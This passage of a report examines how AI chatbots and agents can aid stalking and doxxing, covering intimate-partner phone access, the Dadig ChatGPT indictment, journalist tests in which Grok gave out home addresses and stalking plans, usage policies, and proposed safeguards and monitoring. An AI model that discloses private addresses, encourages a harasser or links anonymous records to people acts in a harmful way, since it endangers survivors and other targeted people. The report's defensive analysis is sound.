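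*Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* assumes a partner who has limited technical skill but can unlock the phone, either with the password or with their own registered fingerprint or face. That person could use a connected agent as easily as its owner, and checking for a valid login would not stop them. Bellini points out that designers of fraud prevention and similar systems mostly have in mind attackers who want money. A partner who reads everything without stealing anything may look like a normal user to such systems.

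The time it takes to read a victim's messages currently gives them some protection. Someone who receives twenty 100-word emails a day gets 730,000 words a year, which would take about 49 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A partner who has the phone for five minutes could read about 1,250 of those words, and would have to guess where to look. An agent could search the whole year's email and summarise the results in the same five minutes.

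An agent can also connect facts that look innocent on their own. A new bank account, a school enquiry in another town and a gap in the calendar could together reveal that someone is about to leave the relationship. A partner looking through the phone by hand might see all three and miss the connection.

The agent's own history may be even more revealing. Someone who is afraid to talk to friends may ask an agent about refuges, custody or opening a bank account, and the agent may store those conversations or a record of their subject. Deleting this history is also risky if the partner regularly checks the phone and notices that it is missing.

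Agents are more dangerous still if they can act as well as read. Freed and colleagues described a survivor whose abuser impersonated her to potential employers and sabotaged her job interviews. An agent with access to her email could impersonate her to employers by writing in her usual style. It could also send the abuser regular updates after she had her phone back. Changing her email password might not cut off the agent's access, because some services keep connected apps logged in after a password change.

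People who leave an abusive partner may still be connected to them through shared accounts or their children's devices. Freed and colleagues heard of at least ten cases in which an abuser gave a child a phone or tablet and used it to learn what was happening in the other parent's home. Parents who share custody may also have to keep a shared calendar, and an abuser's AI agent with access to it could work out the other parent's routine from school runs and medical appointments.

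The same features could sometimes help a survivor. If the agent keeps a record of every request, it may show that somebody questioned it at 3 a.m. while the owner was asleep, which most survivors cannot prove today. If all the connections appear on one page, a clinic can check and remove them faster than by examining a dozen separate accounts. Both benefits require that the survivor can see that page and that the partner cannot alter the record.

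### The ChatGPT stalking case

In the best-known stalking prosecution involving a chatbot, the chatbot allegedly encouraged the defendant rather than searched for people. In December 2025 a federal grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted Brett Dadig, a 31-year-old podcaster, on 14 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) lists allegations involving 11 women in five states. Prosecutors said Dadig had turned up uninvited at women's homes and workplaces, followed and threatened them, and published their names and locations online.

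According to Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*, Dadig called ChatGPT a "therapist" and a "best friend". The indictment alleges that the chatbot encouraged Dadig to keep making the podcast because the "haters" it attracted meant money. The chatbot also allegedly said that Dadig might meet a future wife at a gym, and advised Dadig to keep messaging women and to go to places such as athletic communities. Dadig met many of the victims at gyms.

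Some of this evidence comes from what Dadig said on the podcast, so it may not record the chatbot's exact words. Prosecutors describe a chatbot that agreed with a dangerous user and gave generic dating advice, which for this user meant finding more women to harass. Court Watch's account of the indictment includes no allegation that ChatGPT identified anyone or found anyone's address.

On 19 March 2026, Dadig pleaded guilty to 11 counts, which carried a maximum of 55 years in prison. Two of the women had obtained protection orders, which Dadig violated both online and in person, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). In October 2026, a judge sentenced Dadig to nearly four years in prison and called the behaviour "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to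 years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

In another case, a Florida man used ChatGPT to plan the murder of a former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). He reached a plea deal in August 2026 on charges that included threats and cyberstalking. Colton's *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (2026) also covers the case. Someone who plans an attack with a private investigator or on a forum also risks being reported to the police, but a chatbot user may wrongly assume the conversation is private.

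### How the law treats a delegated search

Using an agent to search is unlikely to be a defence to stalking. The US federal cyberstalking law applies to someone who intends to harass, intimidate or injure a person, or to place them under surveillance for one of those purposes. The stalker must use the internet or another communication service for a course of conduct, meaning at least two acts. That conduct must put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or cause or be reasonably likely to cause substantial emotional distress.

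This wording concerns the stalker's intent and conduct and doesn't require the stalker to type each query. A user who sends an agent to find a victim is using a computer service, much as if they had used a search engine. Federal law also punishes anyone who deliberately causes another person to do something that would be a crime if they did it themselves, so hiring a human to do the searching doesn't avoid liability either.

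Courts have already convicted stalkers who harmed their victims through other people. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *South Carolina Man Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison for Interstate Stalking* concerns a man who placed false food delivery orders online to distress a victim. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Maryland man sentenced for relentlessly cyberstalking victims* describes a campaign of fake advertisements and unwanted services that led to a sentence of eight years and four months. The drivers and tradespeople presumably didn't know they were taking part, and the stalkers remained responsible. A stalker who uses an AI agent has even less room to shift the blame, because an agent can't be guilty of anything.

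A search that the target never discovers is harder to prosecute as stalking. A single search is not a course of conduct, though repeated searches might be. If the searcher never contacts or approaches the target, prosecutors have to prove a hostile purpose from little more than the searches themselves. The searcher's conversation with the agent may provide that proof, since people often tell an agent why they want something, but a careful stalker would give an innocent reason, such as returning lost property.

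An agent might also do more than the user asked, for example by messaging the target's sister to confirm an address. The message is weak evidence that the user intended to harass the target if the user neither wanted nor expected it. But if the user learns of the message and tells the agent to continue, a claim that they didn't want such contact becomes much harder to believe.

Doxxing laws mostly punish publication, so they rarely apply to someone who finds an address but doesn't publish it. The United States has no general federal offence of doxxing, although one federal law protects certain officials, jurors and witnesses. California makes it a crime to distribute someone's personal details electronically with the intent to frighten them and get others to harass them. A user who told an agent to post an address for that purpose would have the required intent, whether a person or the agent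 had found the address.

The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women comes closer to covering the surveillance itself. By June 2027, member states must make it a crime to repeatedly or continuously track or monitor a person's movements and activities by digital means without consent, where this is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalise publishing a person's data to incite others to cause that person physical or serious psychological harm. Using an agent to check every week for signs of where a survivor lives could fall under the first offence, even if the abuser never sends a message. National courts will have to decide whether compiling publicly available information about a person counts as monitoring their movements.

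The company that provides the agent normally has no intent to harass anyone, so a victim would be more likely to sue it for negligence. In Amy Boyer's case, the New Hampshire court recognised a duty of care for a company that had sold information about a named woman to a particular client. It is unclear whether courts would extend that duty to the provider of a general-purpose agent that found the same facts on public pages.

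Protection orders could cover some of what criminal law leaves out. They typically forbid an abuser from contacting or approaching the survivor, and by the time an abuser violates one, they may already be at the survivor's home. If the order also banned the abuser from searching for the survivor, or from having a person or an AI agent do so, police could act earlier. Police would still need to learn of the search from the abuser's devices or from the company that ran the agent.

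## What chatbots and agents do when asked to find someone

A stalker's search can fail at the start if the chatbot refuses to help. As Lin and colleagues note, mainstream commercial assistants often refuse requests that resemble doxxing, so a product may do much less than the model behind it could. It is harder to say how reliably they refuse, because journalists have run most of the public tests, usually on a few names, and the same product has behaved differently from one test to the next.

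### Grok and 33 names

In December 2025 the technology site Futurism asked the free web version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, for the addresses of 33 people who were not public figures. Harrison Dupré describes the test in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, and the OECD's *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* lists press reports of it from 5 December onwards.

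| What Grok returned | Queries |
|---|---|
| Current home address | 10 |
| Out-of-date home address | 7 |
| Accurate work address | 4 |
| Details of people other than the one sought | 12 |
| Refusal | 1 |

These counts add up to 34, so at least one query must fall into two categories. The 12 queries in the fourth row often produced lists of people with similar names and their supposed addresses. Anyone who acted on such a list could go to a stranger's home.

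Grok frequently added details the testers hadn't requested, such as phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses. Twice it gave the user two versions of an answer to choose between. Companies often use such choices to learn which answers people prefer. If xAI did so here, users who picked the fuller version were helping to train Grok to disclose more.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests and cited privacy.

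Later that week Futurism tested whether Grok would help someone approach a particular person. Harrison Dupré reports in *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking* that Grok drew up a plan for running into an invented classmate, and made it more specific as the tester supplied more details. Grok also accepted the tester's claim that a real pop star was their girlfriend, and suggested where to wait for her. When the tester asked about meeting a professional athlete at home, Grok declined to help but still described the house and the places the athlete regularly went.

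ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI resisted the same requests. Some of those requests were easy to recognise because the tester asked how a stalker would behave, and Harrison Dupré points out that a real stalker is unlikely to use that word.

### One reporter's phone number

*ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes a smaller test for the technology site Gizmodo in May 2026. Novak asked five chatbots for Novak's own phone number.

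| Chatbot | Response |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gave a real but old number, and an old home address when asked |
| Grok | Refused, despite repeated pleas |
| Claude | Refused, despite a cover story |
| Perplexity | Refused, but gave a username for the messaging app Signal |
| Gemini | Refused, and offered email addresses that Novak had made public |

ChatGPT seems to have taken both details from a PDF of a records request that Novak sent to a US government agency in 2016. Few people would ever have opened that file, which protected the address until a chatbot could search it. When asked for another number, ChatGPT gave one that belonged to a different person with the same name.

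Gemini refused to give a phone number for the name, but when Novak entered a number that Novak gives out freely, it correctly named the owner. The other four chatbots would not name the owner.

Grok and ChatGPT had almost swapped behaviour since December. The two tests differ too much to show whether xAI tightened Grok's restrictions in between. Futurism asked for the home addresses of private individuals, while Novak asked for one journalist's phone number. Grok also recognised that Novak was the person asking, which could not have happened if a stranger had made the request.

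A more systematic study may follow. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes ongoing research by doctoral student Yael Eiger, with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The notice gives no success rates. It points to Eileen Guo's MIT Technology Review article about the research, which also prompted Novak's test.

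Guo's article included a software developer in Israel who started getting customer service calls because Gemini was giving out the developer's number. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a similar case in Spain, where an engineer received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months after the two chatbots gave the engineer's personal number to customers of pharmacies and other businesses. Because these customers were asking about businesses, a chatbot that refuses only requests about people would still have answered them.

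### How much a small test can establish

Grok gave current addresses for ten of 33 names, which is ample evidence that it had no dependable block against doing so in December 2025. The figure is much weaker as an estimate of how often Grok would find a random American. Even if the 33 names were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 17% and 47%. They probably weren't random, since a tester can only mark an address as current if they already know it or can check it, which favours friends and colleagues.

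Refusals are harder to interpret than disclosures. Suppose a chatbot refuses all *n* requests in a test. The highest disclosure rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a chatbot refuses all 33 requests, the rate at which it complies could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. After a single refusal the rate could be as high as 95%, so one refusal is almost no evidence of how the chatbot will respond to the next request. Futurism doesn't say how many names it tried on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

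Chatbots also generate text partly at random. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (2026) gives this as one reason people struggle to find out what a deployed model associates with them. A chatbot that discloses an address on one attempt in ten will look safe to nine out of ten testers who ask only once.

In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's" home address, and all four refused at first. But the question named nobody, so no chatbot could have supplied an address. The answers show how each product describes its limits, but not whether those limits hold when a user types in a real name.

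Nobody appears to have published a large test of whether consumer chatbots will give out a private individual's address. The larger academic tests have mostly measured other things. Wen and Li, for example, used 822 interviews to test whether models can identify a speaker. To test address requests, researchers would need consenting people with common and rare names, some of them tenants, and would have to ask each question many times.

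### What the companies' rules cover

AI companies publish usage policies that list what customers may not do. A policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but making a chatbot refuse takes training or a filter. The Google and Meta rules in this table are older than the others, and the xAI rule is the one Harrison Dupré quoted in December 2025.

| Company | Rule for users | What its chatbot did |
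|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No unmasking people or compiling dossiers in order to harass, surveil or harm; no tracking without consent | Refused in all the tests above |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | No aggregating, profiling or distributing private or sensitive information without authorization | Refused addresses in December; gave a reporter's old number and address in May |
| xAI, December 2025 | No "violating a person's privacy" | Gave current home addresses for 10 of 33 names; refused one phone number in May |
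| Google, December 2024 | No tracking or monitoring people without consent | Refused addresses and a reporter's number; gave out an engineer's number as a business contact |
| Meta, 2025 rules for its Llama 4 models | No collecting or inferring private information without a legal right | Refused a general request for an address and requests for help with stalking |

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently revised their usage policies. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company based the new version partly on surveillance misuse it had seen over the past year. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now require the company's approval for law enforcement uses, but the main privacy sentence is the same as in a late-2025 copy.

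The dossier clause in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depends on the user's purpose, so it allows someone to look for an old school friend but not for an ex who has fled. But the model receives only the purpose the user states, and both users can say they are looking for a friend. OpenAI's rule depends on the target's permission, so a user can't get around it by lying about their motive. Read strictly, though, it would also rule out the search for the school friend, and perhaps a process server's search for a defendant.

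Neither policy specifies whether a home address counts as private when a people-search site already displays it. Anthropic forbids collecting "non-public contact details" without permission, but a user could argue that an address in a county register is public. OpenAI's phrase "private or sensitive information" is ambiguous in the same way.

xAI's documents were vaguer still. Its model card, which sets out how the company expects Grok to behave, described filters that reject certain classes of harmful request. According to Harrison Dupré, those classes did not include stalking or requests for personal information. Grok's conduct in December is what one would expect if xAI had never told the filters to look for such requests. The company didn't respond to Futurism's questions.

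Claude's record is also more mixed than the table shows. It refused to give out addresses, but in tests by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer from a single anonymous peer review 55% of the time. Anthropic's rule against unmasking people applies only when the user means to harass, surveil or harm them, and a request for an author's name with no other context doesn't show whether the user intends this.

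Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples of forbidden uses for agents, including tracking people's online activities without notice or consent, and building profiles around their sensitive characteristics or personal circumstances. Users are responsible for what their agents do, which is reasonable for a business that builds an agent. But a stalker will ignore that responsibility, so the protection depends on Anthropic noticing the misuse.

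Social networks with built-in AI search have weaker protections. *Profiling for Pennies* reviewed the policies of ten large platforms and found that half explicitly let language models draw on people's posts. The AI search sometimes still produced personal details, including phone numbers, after the user had deleted the original posts. When *Profiling for Pennies* reported these problems to the platforms, some never replied, two asked for details, and only one indicated that it planned to fix anything.

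### Refusing to name a face

Chatbot makers began restricting face recognition before they published rules on dossiers. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4V, an early model that could read images, refused more than 98% of requests to identify people, according to its 2023 system card, or safety report. The journalists' tests all started from names or phone numbers, so they don't show how often current chatbots will name a stranger in a photograph.

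OpenAI prohibits building face recognition databases without consent and identifying people by their biometrics in public spaces in real time. Neither rule covers a user who uploads one photograph of a woman from the gym and asks who she is. The general privacy clause may cover that request, but less explicitly.

Anthropic goes further and bars users from having agents use any facial recognition software or website. The ban covers setups like I-XRAY, in which a separate face search engine recognises the face. It also covers a harmless use, because it has no exception for people who want an agent to find where their own face appears.

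### EPIC's argument

Sherman, writing for EPIC, argues that chatbot companies can fuel doxxing in three ways. The first is giving out addresses directly, as Grok did. Futurism's screenshots show a data broker cited as the source of at least some of those addresses, so Grok was giving users the broker's data without their having to pay or search for it.

Chatbots can also send people to the brokers. After Gemini refused to provide an address, Sherman asked where else to find such information, and it named several people-search sites. ChatGPT described types of sources and named specific brokers only when asked again. Both warned against harassment and stalking. Asking again takes a determined person a few seconds, so the difference between the two answers is small. A survivor trying to get their own listings removed would also need the same names.

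The third way is lobbying. AI companies argue in court and to legislators that they may scrape anything "publicly available" to train their models, and brokers rely on the same freedom to copy public records. Sherman hopes companies will improve on the first two but thinks they are unlikely to change on this one, because scraping is central to their business.

This is the least direct of the three charges. Brokers were copying public records long before chatbots, and Sherman names no broker bill that an AI company helped defeat. A legislature could let companies train models on public records and still stop them from selling a named person's address. But AI companies have little reason to ask for that distinction, and an exemption for publicly available information is already the biggest gap in California's Delete Act.

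### Is the address already one search away?

Both critics partly accept the objection that a chatbot reveals nothing a search engine wouldn't. Harrison Dupré accepts that Grok could be seen as merely sifting existing databases that generally don't break federal privacy law. Sherman acknowledges that a violent person could find a broker through an ordinary search, and blames the brokers for selling addresses. Novak adds that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's phone numbers and addresses to every home, and people considered it normal.

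A phone book helped only someone who knew which city to look in. It didn't list a person's relatives, employer or previous addresses. Someone who moved across the country was no longer listed in their former neighbours' phone books.

How much work a chatbot saves depends on who the target is. For a homeowner with a rare name, the address may appear among the first search results, and a refusal delays the searcher by perhaps a minute. A common name brings up many listings, which the searcher has to compare. In Futurism's test, Grok seemed to do that comparison itself, checking broker data against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. One request with just a first and last name produced a current home address, earlier addresses, a work address, an email address and a phone number. The doctoral students in *Profiling for Pennies* took about 18 minutes to compile a short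 profile of one person by hand, so 33 profiles would take about ten hours.

Futurism didn't run its 33 names through a search engine for comparison, so we don't know how many of the ten current addresses were in the first few results. The reply is mostly right about people whose addresses were there, but Grok did the finding for the rest. The reply is weakest for a tenant with a common name who has just moved, because no single page is likely to link that name to the new address. Someone who has left an abusive partner may well be in that position.

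## Safeguards that can be built into agents

When a chatbot refuses to give out an address, it applies a single safeguard to the user's request. An agent takes many steps between the request and the answer, and its developer can put a control at any of them. Companies can add these safeguards without waiting for a new law or for data brokers to change.

| Where the control acts | What it could catch | Whom it could hinder by mistake |
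|---|---|---|
| Request | A question that asks for a named person's address | People looking for relatives or old friends |
| Plan | A series of ordinary steps that ends at someone's home | Organisers of school reunions |
| Tools and sites | Use of face search, people-search sites or leaked data | Survivors looking for their own listings |
| Pages retrieved | Home addresses and personal phone numbers | Customers of people who work from home |
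| Facts combined | A link between an anonymous record and a named person | Fraud investigators |
| Answer | A name, an address or a description that leads to one | Journalists |
| Account | Repeated searches for one person, or searches for many strangers | Genealogists and recruiters |

### The request

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the product around it. When *Profiling for Pennies* tried other AI products on the same 30 computer scientists, the deep-research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused every request. The same model refused none with ordinary web search and reasoning, and one inside the study's own agent, IcebergExplorer. Qwen3 Coder refused 29 requests when it had no web search, and therefore little to reveal, but none when it could search.

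Current models may behave differently, but a developer who builds an agent on another company's model can't assume that the agent will refuse what that company's own product refuses.

### Countermeasures that failed, and the case for checking plans

*Profiling for Pennies* also considered defences for model vendors, for the people profiled and for the publishers of information about them.

| Who acts | Measure | Share of attempts stopped |
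|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | An instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks | 0%, except 6.88% at one stage with GPT-4o |
| Person profiled | Text on their own page telling an agent to ignore its task | At most 0.23% |
| Person profiled | False facts on their own page | At most 0.23% |
| Person profiled | Both kinds of text together | 0% |
| Publisher | Removing hidden file data, unlinking accounts, using initials | Not tested |

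The researchers added the vendor's instruction at four stages: scoring search results, extracting facts, updating the profile and drawing conclusions. They counted malformed output as a success for the defence, so even these figures may overstate how well it works.

The instruction probably failed because each request covered only a small part of the work. A request to rate a search result for relevance gives little sign that the result will go into a dossier. The whole plan shows more of the purpose, so a second model could review it before the agent starts searching and block the plan if it ends with finding a private individual's home or daily routine.

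Such a check requires an extra model call and adds a short delay. It would also flag someone who wants 60 postal addresses for a school reunion, so it needs a milder option than stopping the task, such as limiting the agent to contact details that people have published for that purpose.

Checking an agent's plan works best when one company runs the whole agent. IcebergExplorer's own software coordinated the work and sent the models separate pieces of it, so a model vendor would have had to reconstruct the plan from all the requests on the account.

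The publishers' measures are sensible but would remove only some of the clues. Of the 49 PDF files that IcebergExplorer collected in one run, 15 listed an author in their metadata. Seven of 49 images still had camera data, which in some cases included a location. A website can delete such data automatically, and readers would lose almost nothing. Replacing a prizewinner's name with initials has a bigger downside, because the winner may want the credit.

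### Tools, sites and pages

A provider can block a tool or a website with ordinary software, so the block doesn't depend on the model's judgement. Anthropic already forbids using agents for facial recognition, but a technical block would also stop users who ignore the policy.

Blocking an agent from a site is easy but may not protect people much. In AgentDoxx, Wen and Li hid the forum where people had introduced themselves, but the best models still identified almost half of those people, often through other pages. Blocking people-search sites would do more for a tenant whose new address appears only there.

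A list of banned sites also can't cover everything an agent might do. Paleka and colleagues report that their agent found some facts by methods other than web search. Banning sites also doesn't remove information that models have memorised. Wen and Li estimate that, for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, a defence aimed only at retrieved evidence would not prevent about half of the successful identifications. Memorisation probably matters less for the home addresses of people who aren't famous.

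Another option is to filter each page before the model reads it. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) applies privacy rules outside the model, when a system retrieves documents. It notes that nobody knows in advance which documents an agent will open, so a filter has to check each page as it arrives. Filtering at this stage is promising because models in AgentDoxx rarely missed the right person once that person appeared in the search results.

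Filters often can't distinguish a home address from a business address. A plumber who works from home, for example, has one address for both. Removing it can lose the plumber customers, but leaving it in can help a stalker find the plumber's home. One workable rule would be to keep an address that people publish on their own business page and remove the same address when it comes from a people-search page.

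### Facts that the agent combines

Sometimes no single page contains anything that a filter should remove. In one dossier that Paleka and colleagues' agent compiled, the dates of two relationships overlapped, which revealed an affair that the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents link records and what is lost by preventing it. They gave models two invented tables of ten records each. One table was anonymous, and exactly one person appeared in both. In some tests, they asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. In others, they asked the model to find a particular customer in the anonymous table. They then repeated the tests with a privacy instruction.

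| Request | Model | Person linked, before and after the instruction | Task score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Ordinary analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a particular customer | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a particular customer | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

Without the instruction, Claude 4.5 identified the person in 77% of the ordinary analyses, even though the user hadn't asked it to identify anyone. An agent can therefore expose someone by accident, and a control that checks only for suspicious requests would miss such cases.

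The instruction almost stopped this linking, but it lowered scores on ordinary work by 5 to 10 points. Claude 4.5's score fell much further when the user wanted to identify a particular customer, which Ko and colleagues call over-refusal. Part of that drop is hard to count as a loss, because the user had asked for the link that the instruction was meant to prevent. Still, one of the example requests was a fraud investigation, and a company with a lawful reason to search its own records would find such an agent useless.

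These tables were much tidier than data on the web. Each model also had only 60 tasks per type of request, so a 0% result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%.

### Why checking only the answer misses so much

Wen and Li tested a similar instruction with agents that could search the web. They told the models not to identify, infer or reconstruct anyone's identity, then asked them to name the speakers in 143 of the synthetic interviews. Across 12 configurations (1,716 attempts), average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the interviews had produced.

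Behaviour varies widely around the average. The last column of this table shows how often the right name appeared in the search results despite the instruction.

| Configuration | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Right name in the search results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, highest effort | 95.1% | 0% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 0% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.2% | 7.0% | 33% |
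| GLM-5.3 Flash | 97.2% | 24.5% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.2% | 50.3% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 42.7% | 47.6% | 57% |

The models withheld a name in 989 attempts. In 37% of these, the right name had already appeared in the search results. In 58%, the answer still gave details that distinguished the person from others. One answer left out the name but gave the person's field, position and two institutions.

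A filter that looks only for names would pass all 989 answers, but a user could probably find the person by pasting such a description into a search engine. The agent's working record can also reveal the name, since many products show users which pages an agent has opened. An agent with access to email could also write to the person without ever giving the user a name.

GPT-5.6 Terra usually returned an empty answer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro described the identifying evidence in 99% of the cases where it withheld a name. Someone who checked only their accuracy would judge the two models equally safe, so a useful check has to cover the agent's searches, the pages it visits and its description of the evidence, as well as any name it gives. Providers already have these records for agents they run themselves, but checking them costs money and subjects more of the user's activity to review.

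The instruction also did little to prevent misidentification. The models still named somebody in 727 attempts, and only about half of those names were right. Weaker models made most of these attempts because they largely did not follow the instruction.

When users ask for a method instead of a name, a partial refusal can still reveal the method. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), the chatbot described how to sort people by their political views on a large scale, then said it couldn't provide a working script.

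AgentDoxx and *Profiling for Pennies* seem to disagree about whether instructions work. The models in AgentDoxx were mostly newer, but they also received the whole task at once, which made its conflict with the instruction detectable. IcebergExplorer's models received only fragments of the task. Instructions therefore seem worth using in a provider's own product, but they offer much less protection when an outside developer controls the steps.

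### Whether agents respect context

*Contextual integrity*, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004, offers a finer rule than "never identify anyone", which would stop an agent from finding out who wrote a novel. Under this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it suits the setting the information came from. Whether it does depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the conditions on which it is shared.

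To help runners join, a running club might post on its website that a member leads the Tuesday session from a car park by the river. If a stranger asks an agent where that member will be on Tuesday, answering would give the same published information to a different recipient for a different purpose.

Researchers have built several tests of whether agents follow norms for handling private information. AgentDAM, from 2025, measures whether web agents use or disclose private information that a task doesn't require, according to *AgentCIScope* (2026). *Capable but Careless* (2026) gives agents tasks that span several applications and require them to share some information and withhold the rest. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) adds images, and *IDP-Bench* (2026) covers information that concerns several people at once.

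*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) cites a study in which agents usually judged correctly whether a disclosure was appropriate, but still often leaked information when carrying out a user's instructions. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) describes the same gap between judgement and behaviour. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents disclose more after they see other agents disclosing. These findings favour enforcing rules with separate software, since a model's own judgement may be less reliable during a task.

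Most of these tests measure whether an agent protects information entrusted to it. In a search for a person, the information is already on the web, and the user perhaps shouldn't receive it. An agent could score well by guarding its user's email, then help that user find a former girlfriend. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the question of whose consent counts when an agent affects a bystander who has never used it. The tests would be more relevant to stalking if they included such bystanders.

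### Patterns across an account

Some misuse only becomes visible over time. A user who searches for the same "old friend" every week for a year may be waiting for an abuse survivor's new address to appear, even though each search looks harmless by itself. A provider could count searches for the same private individual and refuse to run them on a schedule. It could also limit how many private individuals one account may look up in a day, which would hinder a fraudster targeting thousands of people but would not stop a stalker searching for one person.

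The main drawback of automatically detecting stalkers is false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 accounts in a million belong to stalkers, and that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other accounts. It would flag 80 stalkers and about 1,000 other people, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to stalkers. That is far too few to justify reporting every flagged user to the police, but it could justify having a human review the account or pausing the user's searches for the person they are trying to find.

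Monitoring also requires the provider to keep a record of whom users search for. Some users are survivors checking on a dangerous former partner, and a leak could endanger them. It would reduce this risk if the provider stored a scrambled code for each person sought and deleted it after some months, and the provider could still count repeated searches.

There is little evidence on how well agents or their monitors handle a long series of requests. No known privacy test follows a single agent through a sequence of tasks in a changing environment, according to *PrivacyFlow*.

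### One request, two possible senders

In an invented request, a man writes that he lost touch with his sister Hannah eleven years ago, after a family quarrel. He gives her full name, birth date, trade and last known town, and asks where she lives now.

Hannah's violent former husband could send the same message, because he knows the same facts. A brother could also be telling the truth about the quarrel and still be the person she is hiding from. No agent, however skilled, can distinguish these cases by reading the request.

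If the agent gives everyone the address, the expected good outweighs the expected harm only when

H / B < (1 − s) / s

Here s is the share of such requests that come from dangerous people, H is the average harm from giving one of them the address, and B is the average benefit of giving it to anyone else. If one sender in 50 is dangerous, sharing the address does more good than harm only if H is less than 49 times B. Nobody knows s, and people will disagree about how to weigh a reunion against an assault. An agent can avoid much of that disagreement by responding in a way that removes most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit.

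| Response | What a safe brother gets | What a dangerous former husband gets |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Nothing | Nothing from this agent |
| Ask for a purpose | The address, after an explanation | The address, after a lie |
| Verify the requester | The address, after showing documents | Nothing if he has to prove he is her brother |
| Withhold the address | Perhaps news that she is alive and well | The same news, but no location |
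| Relay a message | A reply, if Hannah wants to send one | One message to Hannah, but no location |

An agent can be built to refuse requests for a private individual's address. This safeguard is simple to build, but it also denies help to people with honest reasons for asking, such as a brother looking for his sister. It protects the person being sought only if her address is hard to find elsewhere.

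*Asking for a purpose* stops only people who admit they want to do harm. Some do, since people on the infidelity forums described their suspicions openly to strangers. A stated purpose may also serve as evidence later, but the agent can't check it, so it shouldn't release an address just because the purpose sounds convincing.

*Verification* proves who is asking but doesn't show whether Hannah wants that person to find her. It can even mislead, because a close relationship looks like a good reason to search, yet survivors are often hiding from partners or relatives. The provider also has to collect identity documents, which could leak, as sensitive uploads to ClarityCheck did. People without documents lose access altogether.

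Withholding a person's home address protects them only if the agent also withholds everything else that could be used to find them. Amy Boyer's killer already had her home address and paid to find out where she worked. The agent would also have to leave out the person's employer, regular activities and any photographs that reveal where they live, and keep these details out of any search record the user can open.

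*Relaying a message* is the only one of these responses that lets Hannah decide whether to be in touch. The Salvation Army's family tracing service in Britain gives a relative's contact details to the person searching only if the relative agrees. Similarly, an agent could find a likely contact address without showing it to the user, then send Hannah a short standard notice that someone who says he is her brother would like to hear from her.

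The user should get the same response whether the agent found nobody, Hannah refused, or she never replied, since any difference could reveal that she is alive and reachable. A standard notice keeps the user from including threats, but learning that someone is looking for her may still frighten her. She needs a way to block further notices and save a copy for the police. If the agent has found the wrong Hannah, a stranger gets a puzzling letter, which is much less harmful than a visit from an angry man.

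Relaying is also expensive. The agent still has to find the addresses, and somebody has to protect them, deliver the notices and deal with complaints. An AI company may do better to partner with an existing tracing charity than to run its own service.

### Journalists, process servers and survivors

Journalists sometimes need to identify people who want to stay hidden, such as the owner of a shell company or an official who runs an anonymous account. A rule that protects only private individuals would still allow much of this work, but it is often unclear whether someone is a private individual until the reporter has identified them. An AI company could give verified newsrooms wider access, but freelancers would have more trouble qualifying, and a reporter investigating the police might not want the company to keep a list of the people they had searched for.

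Reporters also need to reach people for comment. A relayed message could reach someone whose home address doesn't belong in the story, though it can't replace a conversation at their door.

Process servers have a stronger claim to an address, and a provider could check their case numbers against court records. It could then release the address only to the process server, for that case alone, and keep a record of the disclosure. The check would confirm that a lawsuit exists, but not that the person who filed it means well. Most US states run address confidentiality programmes that give survivors a substitute address and can usually accept legal papers on their behalf. An agent should direct the process server to such a programme when one is available.

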